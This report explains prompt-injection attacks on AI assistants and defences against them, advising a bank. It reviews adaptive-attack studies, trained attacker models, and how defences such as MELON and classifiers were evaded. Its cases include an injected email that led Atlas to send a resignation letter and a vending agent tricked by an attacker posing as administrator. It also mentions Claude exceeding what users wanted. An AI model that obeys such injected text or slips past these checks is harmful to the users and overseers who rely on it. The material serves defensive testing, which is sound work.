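A fixed set of attacks is easy to repeat, and a sudden rise in failed tests is a good warning that an update has made an application worse. But a real attacker who fails will try something else. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence to design the attack, often revising it after each failure.

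*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested injections repeatedly on 1,024 tasks. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, worked on the study with two universities. Most of the initial injections came from real web pages. If an injection failed, one LLM studied the assistant's response and others rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts in total.

| Model under attack | Original injection | After revision | After revision, to change an answer | After revision, to change data or take an action |
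|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

Kimi K2 did better than Sonnet 5 against the original injections, but was about three times as easy to fool once the attacker could revise them, so the fixed test was a poor guide even to which model was safer. The last two columns matter to the bank because they cover changed answers, such as a false summary, and actions, such as a transfer. The bank would overestimate the risk of theft if it tested only for false summaries, and would underestimate the risk of misleading its customers if it tested only for transfers.

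Testing whether a model can spot injections does not replace attacking it. In 74% of the cases where a model in this study followed an injection during a task, the same model had correctly flagged that page in a separate detection test.

### Twelve defences, attacked again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks against 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. Each automated attack repeatedly proposed text, scored the results, and used the best candidates to propose more. One version used gradients from the model's weights, another trained the attacking LLM with reinforcement learning, and a third had an LLM rewrite the most promising attacks. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers.

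| Approach | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Add wording to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Train the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Add a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Use a check hidden from the attacker | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |
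| | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaking, and the other ten defend against prompt injection. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. The successful attacks presented the harmful action as a necessary step in carrying out that request, so repeating the request did not stop them.

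MELON runs the model twice, once with the user's real request and once with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the model makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the returned text rather than the user. Attackers who knew this added a sentence telling the model to ignore their instructions if it was only summarising. The harmful call then appeared in the first run but not the second.

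These results are strong evidence against the original claims, but they don't measure how often criminals would succeed. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and gave the search attack each detector's confidence score, which a vendor could hide. They also didn't run the same tests on every defence, so PIGuard's 71% does not show that it is the best of the 12 defences.

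On a subset of the scenarios, the search attack succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them. Testing with the search attack alone would therefore have missed vulnerabilities in nearly a third of those scenarios.

### OpenAI's trained attackers

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an LLM that the company trained to attack its own browser. The attacker writes a candidate injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns the predicted reasoning and actions of the browser's assistant. The attacker can revise and retry several times before it submits a final version. Reinforcement learning then makes the attacker more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that worked.

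One of its attacks was an email planted in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the assistant read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the assistant on attacks like this and released it to all Atlas users.

OpenAI's internal attacker could read the assistant's hidden reasoning, and the company hoped this would keep it ahead of outsiders. Zenity reported its attacks on Atlas 20 days after OpenAI's post. Zenity may have developed them before the update, but the internal attacker evidently had not made Atlas safe from a small outside team.

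Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe OpenAI's next attacker, which trains alongside the models it attacks:

1. The system pauses an assistant partway through a task and lets GPT-Red edit one thing that an outsider could plausibly control, such as an email or a search result.
2. GPT-Red tests ideas on the assistant, then submits its best one.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by editing something an outsider could not reach.
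4. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The assistant earns one for resisting it and finishing the user's task.
5. Training updates both models, and the cycle begins again with a harder opponent on each side.

An attacker trained against a single model often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so the researchers trained it against many models at once. The finished attacker, GPT-Red, also worked outside its training. It practised on a simulation of a vending machine that an AI agent runs in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real one. By posing as an administrator, it got the price of an expensive item cut to 50 cents.

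### How well do current models resist?

Companies now publish many more figures than they did in 2025, but they rarely measure the same thing. The table gives attack success rates from tests published in 2026:

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, in Anthropic's system card | 1 | 0.2% |
| | | 15 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | Same | 15 | 16.5% |
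| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | GPT-Red, run by OpenAI without system-level safeguards | Average over attempts | Under 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind's own attack, without outside safeguards | 150 | 13% |
| | | 320 | 34% |

The Gray Swan figures come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report on the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. Those scenarios are not a random sample of the attacks Opus 5 will face, but even if they were, a true attack success rate of 2.3% would still be plausible.

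GPT-5.6's two results are very different, partly because OpenAI averaged over attempts while Gray Swan counted whether any of 15 attempts succeeded. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. To test the effect of this, Wallace and colleagues kept GPT-Red's strongest attacks and some entire types of task out of the training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests, but it resisted every human-written attack from the earlier competition except one, which the researchers judged the scorer had misgraded.

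The Gemini figures come from *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). The attackers were 16 copies of an LLM in eight teams, which shared notes and their best attempts. In the main comparison, copies of Gemini 3.8 Flash did not succeed against Gemini 4 Argon in any of 100 scenarios within 150 attempts. The formula for a run of failures would put the plausible success rate below 3%. But when the attackers were copies of Gemini 4 Argon itself, they succeeded in 13 scenarios. The formula accounts only for chance in a sample, not for attackers the tester didn't try.

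These figures probably overstate the danger of theft. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions as goals, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a request to book a tutor, to test whether a model would obey the wrong person rather than whether it could recognise harm. A model might accept such an action but refuse to send money to a stranger. The researchers respond that an attacker could do harm by combining individually harmless steps, such as listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals.

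Three widely used open models did far worse. The same attack succeeded within 320 attempts against Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 99 of the 100 scenarios. A developer who chose one of these models to save money would rely almost entirely on the rest of the application for protection.

Few published tests show how much other safeguards help. Superalign attributes one such test to Anthropic, in which Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen. Within 200 attempts, attacks succeeded 78.6% of the time with the safeguards off and 57.1% with them on. In a more restricted programming environment, no attacks succeeded with or without the safeguards. If the figures are right, the type of task mattered more than the safeguards.

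Ranking models by comparing figures from separate tests is unwise. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that Gray Swan trained its automated attacker, Shade, against Claude models, so Shade may be less well suited to attacking others. Newer models are not always safer. On *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 but only 8.4% of the time against the smaller GPT-5-Nano, perhaps because a weaker model is worse at carrying out an attacker's instructions.

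### A test plan for the bank

A published score describes a model in someone else's application. The bank has its own prompt, tools and permission checks, so it needs its own test:

1. **State the harmful action.** For example, the transfer log shows a payment that the test customer did not request, or one that went to a different payee. A vaguer goal, such as "the assistant misbehaves", would leave the result to the judge's opinion.
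2. **Test the whole application.** Use a copy of the real system with fake accounts, and leave every filter and confirmation step on. A second run with the outer safeguards off shows how much the bank depends on them.
3. **Search for attacks.** Let people and an LLM revise their messages after each failure, and record how many attempts they make. The study by Chen and colleagues used ordinary commercial models for this, so the bank does not have to train an attacker of its own.
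4. **Measure what the search finds.** Repeat the best attacks without changes, each time in a new conversation with the accounts reset. If one of them fails 300 times in a row, its success rate is probably below 1%.
5. **Include ordinary requests.** An assistant that refuses every transfer would pass all the attack tests and be useless to customers.
6. **Repeat the test on a schedule and after any change** to the model, the system prompt or the tools.

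Steps 3 and 4 need to stay separate. Each attempt in a search builds on the last, so the share that succeed measures the search more than any particular attack. Repeating a finished attack in new conversations gives nearly independent trials, so the formula for a run of failures then applies.

Small changes in an attack's success rate take many runs to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing that an update had raised the rate from 2% to 4%, the bank would need about 1,100 runs on each version. Repeating the old attacks after an update is therefore best for catching large mistakes, such as a rule missing from the prompt. The bank should also search for new attacks, since an old one that no longer works may work again after a small change.

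The bank could use two OWASP documents alongside this plan. The AI Testing Guide is broader, with tests of the application, model, infrastructure and data, and it treats direct and indirect prompt injection separately. The AI Security Verification Standard lists requirements that a reviewer can check one at a time. This works well for requirements such as a permission check, which is either present or missing. Resistance to prompt injection can't be recorded as a simple yes or no, so the bank should also record the attacker, the number of attempts and the success rate.

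### When is an unreliable attack a vulnerability?

Companies have declined reports of attacks on browsers and coding assistants for several reasons, including that the researchers had not shown a complete attack. Unreliability alone is a poor reason to decline a report. Vendors of conventional software fix race conditions, which are flaws that an attacker can use only when two operations happen at just the right moment, even if most attempts fail.

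A single verified success proves that an attack is possible. Ten failed attempts by the vendor do not refute the report, because an attack with a 5% success rate fails ten times in a row about 60% of the time. Researchers can prevent much of the dispute over whether an attack works by reporting the model version, the date, the logs, and the number of attempts and successes. They should also state what the attacker must control and what the user has to do.

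How urgently the vendor responds should depend on the attack's success rate, the harm it does and the cost of trying again. An attack that causes an unwanted transfer 1% of the time is serious if the attacker can email every customer for almost nothing. The vendor can treat an oddly worded summary as an ordinary quality defect, even if the attack succeeds half the time.

Some vulnerability reports should not need a success rate. If a tool accepts any account number, or an extension can press the approval button, the researcher has found a missing check in ordinary code. The vendor can confirm the flaw by assuming that the model follows the attacker's instructions, and a more resistant model would only hide the flaw, not fix it. By this standard, Roesner and Kohlbrenner's report on browsers did not need the complete injection that OpenAI wanted.

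When only the model's judgement failed, it makes sense to define the vulnerability by the attack's route, such as "a stranger's message can start a transfer", rather than by its wording. Otherwise a researcher could report the same weakness again with each new wording, and a vendor could close each report by blocking a phrase. The vendor also needs enough runs to show that a fix worked. If an attack used to succeed 20% of the time, 14 failures in a row are good evidence that the rate has fallen. If it succeeded 1% of the time, the vendor would need about 300. In both cases, the vendor would still have to test other wordings.

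## Which defences limit the damage of a fooled model?

An injection that works 1% of the time could still cause about 100 unwanted transfers if it reached 10,000 of a bank's customers. The bank can lower that rate by training the model, marking strangers' text or screening it. Adaptive attacks have broken most published defences of these kinds, so the bank also needs limits that do not depend on the model's judgement, such as building the application so that a fooled assistant cannot complete a transfer alone.

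### Lowering the odds

Developers train a model to resist injection by giving it fetched text that contains instructions and rewarding it for continuing the user's task. If this is done crudely, the model becomes worse at its job. *PromptArmor* (2025) excludes SecAlign, a well-known training method, from its comparison because the trained models did poorly on AgentDojo even without an attack. This was largely because they had become worse at following instructions.

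Marking is cheaper. The application puts tags or other signals around untrusted text and tells the model to treat it as data. A detector is a separate model that looks for injections and removes or blocks them. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested both on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, using attacks generated for the benchmark:

| Defence | Coding site: attacks that worked | Ordinary tasks done | Shopping: attacks that worked | Ordinary tasks done | Daily life: attacks that worked | Ordinary tasks done |
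|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 65% | 40.6% | 35% | 90.5% | 40% |
| Marking (Spotlighting) | 45.0% | 50% | 36.1% | 25% | 83.0% | 35% |
| Detector (PIGuard) | 11.7% | 30% | 13.3% | 40% | 19.0% | 5% |

Marking hardly helped. The detector stopped most attacks, but on daily-life tasks it also stopped nearly all the useful work. The scores for ordinary tasks are all multiples of five, so the sets of tasks were probably small, and the smaller differences between scores may be due to chance.

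Detectors can also miss well-written attacks. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT. It reads like a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring and claims that the assistant is authorised to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. The attack worked 50% of the time when the user made one particular request. OpenAI says that screening tools usually miss such attacks because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

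### Limits that still hold

OpenAI compares an assistant to a customer-service employee who can issue refunds. Some callers will deceive the employee, so the company caps the refunds in software. The bank can treat its assistant the same way:

| Limit | At the bank | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The assistant that reads messages has no transfer tool | Harm that needs no tool, such as a false summary |
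| Checks in code | The transfer service accepts only saved payees, up to a daily limit | An unwanted payment that satisfies both rules |
| Blocked outgoing traffic | The chat page loads nothing from outside sites | An approved service that forwards requests, as in EchoLeak |
| Confirmation | The customer approves the payee and amount | A customer who approves without reading, or software that presses the button |

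David C passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when an LLM processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. For example, an assistant that has just read a stranger's message shouldn't be able to start a transfer from a customer's account, because the stranger can't.

He also recommends logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. From the logs, the bank could notice an account whose assistant keeps requesting forbidden transfers. Logging would not catch an attacker who practises on a copy of the assistant elsewhere.

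### CaMeL: keeping track of where each value came from

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a paper from Google and ETH Zurich, introduces CaMeL, which builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to use two LLMs. The privileged model plans the work and can call tools, but receives only the user's request. The quarantined model processes untrusted text but has no tools. It stores its answers under labels, which the privileged model can pass to tools without reading the answers.

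Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the flaw that the CaMeL paper found in his design. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. In CaMeL, the privileged model turns this into a short program in a restricted form of Python:

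| Step | Who carries it out | Where the result came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the latest meeting notes | Tool | The notes, which other people may have edited |
| 2. Extract the document's name | Quarantined model | The notes |
| 3. Extract Bob's address | Quarantined model | The notes |
| 4. Fetch the document with that name | Tool | The user's files, chosen using the notes |
| 5. Email the document to the address | Tool, after a policy check | |

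Text in the notes cannot add a sixth step, because the privileged model finished writing the program before anything opened the notes. But an attacker who can edit the notes can still replace Bob's address with their own, or add an instruction that makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address. If the two models are the only protection, step 5 then sends the document to the attacker.

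CaMeL adds a custom interpreter to run the program. The interpreter tags every value with its source and who may read it, and carries those tags over to anything calculated from that value. Before step 5, it checks the tags against a policy written in ordinary code. In Willison's example, the policy allows an email to a known, trusted address and requires the user's approval for any other. The attacker's address is unknown, so CaMeL sends the document only if the user approves.

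The interpreter would show the same prompt for Bob's real address if Bob were a new contact. CaMeL's prompt lets the user stop a theft that would otherwise happen silently, but only if the user checks the address.

An attacker might change the document's name instead, so that Bob receives a confidential file. A rule about trusted addresses would allow this. A rule that documents may be sent only to people who already have access to them would stop the email, but it would also stop the user from sharing a file with Bob for the first time.

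### What CaMeL costs and what it misses

According to Willison, the CaMeL paper claims that the system "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, tested it on the same benchmark with 15 models that anyone can download, 13 of them with 12 billion weights or fewer. They compared it with Progent, in which the model writes a list of permissions for code to enforce, and with their own design:

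| Defence | Successful attacks in 13,935 attempts | Ordinary tasks done | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks, and 17 of its 20 failures involved a single small model. But it also more than halved the amount of useful work completed. Much of this loss came from programs that failed to run, which happened in more than 15% of trials on eight of the 15 models. This failure rate can be lower with larger models. Within the Gemma 4 family, it fell from 22.9% to 3.3% as model size increased, so the 24.9% is a poor guide to how CaMeL would perform with a leading hosted model.

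The overhead also occurs with larger models. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured CaMeL with GPT-4o and found that the median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence.

CapLite's code allows an action only if the user's own request states the recipient, amount or object. The model does not write any security rules. In the example with Bob, CapLite would stop and ask the user, because Bob's address appears only in the notes. The researchers did not answer such questions during the test and counted those tasks as failures, so CapLite would have done slightly better with a real user. The same researchers designed CapLite, and nobody else has reported testing it yet.

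Neither design can guarantee a true answer. The attack counts exclude 20 AgentDojo cases per model in which the attacker only wants a certain sentence in the assistant's reply. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states that injected text cannot add a call to a fixed plan, but it can make an answer wrong, and the plan will use that answer. At the bank, a stranger could still get a false statement into a customer's summary.

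The same paper describes how a plan's choices can leak data. Suppose a program has the quarantined model check whether a supplier's invoice looks correct, then sends the supplier one of two fixed replies depending on the answer. The model can also see the company's private notes, and an instruction in the invoice makes it answer "yes" if the notes mention a takeover and "no" otherwise. Both replies are harmless text with harmless tags, but the supplier can tell from the reply whether the notes mention a takeover. An interpreter can prevent this by also tagging everything that depends on the answer, but it would then have to block or query many legitimate replies.

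CaMeL trusts the user's request, so it does not protect a user who pastes an attacker's text into that request. It is also less suited to tasks that the privileged model cannot plan in advance, such as doing whatever an accountant's email says, because the necessary steps are in the untrusted text. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, too. Willison says that after two decades in application security he has enough trouble with such policies himself, and he is nervous about any system that expects users to think about them.

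### Simpler designs for narrower jobs

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that a general-purpose assistant can offer reliable safety guarantees with current models. They describe six designs that each give up some flexibility. In all six, untrusted text that the assistant has read must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

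| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little through fetched text |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | Change what goes into a call, such as an email's text |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Get a document into the wrong category |
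| Dual LLM | One model plans and another reads | Change the values that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the text the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's words before the model writes its reply | Influence the choice of action, but not the reply's wording |

These are much easier to build than CaMeL. An action selector would suit the part of the bank's app that directs customers to the right settings page. It could not summarise an inbox, because the model would have to read the messages. Map-reduce would be enough for sorting messages into "urgent" and "not urgent", and the worst a stranger could do is get their own message marked urgent.

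### What vendors had deployed by late 2026

Chrome's assistant uses a checking model, based partly on the dual-LLM design and CaMeL, that reviews each proposed action against the user's goal and can veto it (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). The model receives a description of the action but not the web page, so instructions on the page cannot reach it directly.

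Anthropic uses a similar check in Claude Code, its programming assistant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that receives the user's messages and the assistant's tool requests, but not the files and web pages the assistant has read or its explanations for the requests. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and file operations outside the project folder, but not ordinary edits inside the folder.

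In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real, mostly harmless requests. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

A checker that never sees the untrusted text can't verify whether a detail is right. If a customer asks the assistant to pay the rent and a stranger's message supplies a false account number, the resulting transfer looks like what the customer asked for. To catch this, the bank would have to compare the number with the customer's saved payees.

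Chrome's design also limits which sites the assistant can read and which it can act on during a task, and hides from it any embedded frames that come from unrelated sites. Parker says Chrome launched with a simpler version that tracked only one list of sites. This is consistent with Roesner and Kohlbrenner's finding in early 2026 that Chrome's assistant could read a frame from another site. Chrome also restricts addresses written by the model to known public ones, because an address can contain stolen data.

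ChatGPT has a check with a similar purpose, called Safe Url, that looks for information from the conversation in outgoing requests. If it finds any, it either shows the user what would be sent and asks for approval, or blocks the request. OpenAI claims only that this prevents unnoticed leaks through the URL itself, not that the page is trustworthy.

OpenAI's strictest protection is Lockdown Mode. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), it became available on enterprise plans in February and began reaching personal accounts in June. It turns off agent mode and deep research and limits web browsing to saved copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. ChatGPT may also stop displaying images in its answers, which would block the route EchoLeak used.

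OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page lists the setting's gaps. An injection in an uploaded file can still produce a wrong answer. The setting does not affect Codex's network access, and in company workspaces administrators decide which connected apps remain available. Users can also turn it off for a single chat. Someone who does this to get a missing feature back may remove the protection just when the assistant needs to go online.

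Phone assistants rely heavily on user confirmations, which Google extended in Gemini after the calendar attacks. Confirmations work badly if the assistant answers them itself. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) points out that an assistant that works from screenshots and a description of the screen cannot tell a genuine permission pop-up from a fake one.

### Do people read confirmations?

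Users must give permission before Chrome's assistant opens certain sensitive sites, including banking sites, or signs in with a saved password. The assistant is also meant to pause before it makes a purchase or payment or sends a message. The usefulness of these checks depends on how carefully people respond to them.

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial reason to show that people answer permission prompts carelessly. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers programmed with the assistant. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

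People also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Adding their judgement to the classifier's would have stopped almost no additional dangerous commands, because they caught only six that it had allowed.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been more careless than usual. But Anthropic's customers approve 97% of real permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off. Most of those approvals are probably correct, but mistakes can cause harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with assistants and files, and found that inadequate user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the assistant proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt had not made the effect clear, for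 example because it named a script but didn't show what the script would do.

If the bank's customers were as inattentive as the testers, a confirmation would stop about 14 of the 100 unwanted transfers. Customers would probably do better, because a payment prompt is rare and mentions money. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that people pay more attention to some questions than others. However, users may reject many plans because they are bad ideas rather than because they are unsafe.

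*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends that an approval restate what the user wanted, apply to one exact action, and explain the combined consequences of that action and earlier ones. A prompt such as "Allow the assistant to continue?" does none of this. The bank could instead show "Pay £900 to an account you have never paid before", and skip the prompt for routine payments to saved payees so that prompts stay unusual.

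In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software workers, participants' permission decisions also depended on whether they could undo an action. A bank could hold the first payment to a new account for a day and notify the customer, who would then have a second chance to notice the payment.

Anthropic drew a different conclusion from its study and made the classifier the default in Claude Code in August 2026. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The new default seems reasonable for routine programming, where people were already approving nearly everything. Anthropic still advises developers to review high-stakes changes themselves.

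In an outside test of Claude Code with the classifier on, none of the 720 injection attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the test is limited evidence that the classifier helps.

### Should one assistant have all three powers?

EchoLeak needed private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, a combination that Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". The strict defence is never to give one assistant all three. A developer can leave out whichever is least useful, for instance by letting an assistant search the web but not read the user's mail.

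Most vendors combine all three and try to contain the damage, because an assistant that reads mail and sends replies needs them all. OpenAI calls Lockdown Mode unnecessary for most users. David C also recommends containment, but his rule about dropping privileges is close to the strict view, because an assistant that has read a stranger's email would lose access to anything the stranger could not use.

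A good argument for the strict view is that removing a power works against every wording of an attack, including those nobody has tried, while a classifier's miss rate applies only to the attacks in its test. But the three-part rule is about stolen data, so it does not cover every harmful action. For example, an assistant with no private data could still delete a shared file on a stranger's instructions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' principle is safer because it covers any harmful action that untrusted text could trigger.

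The bank can follow that principle with little inconvenience to customers by splitting its assistant in two. One part summarises messages and has no tools, and the other starts transfers but never reads anything a stranger wrote. The second part must not read the references on incoming payments either, because strangers can write them. A customer could no longer say "Pay my landlord what he asks for in his message", but could read the summary and type the amount.

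An office assistant that answers mail is harder to split, because each reply depends on what a stranger wrote. Its developer could have it draft replies for the user to send, which keeps most of the convenience. If the assistant must send replies unattended, the developer can track data as CaMeL does to restrict who receives what, and should not give the assistant access to files whose loss would seriously harm the company.
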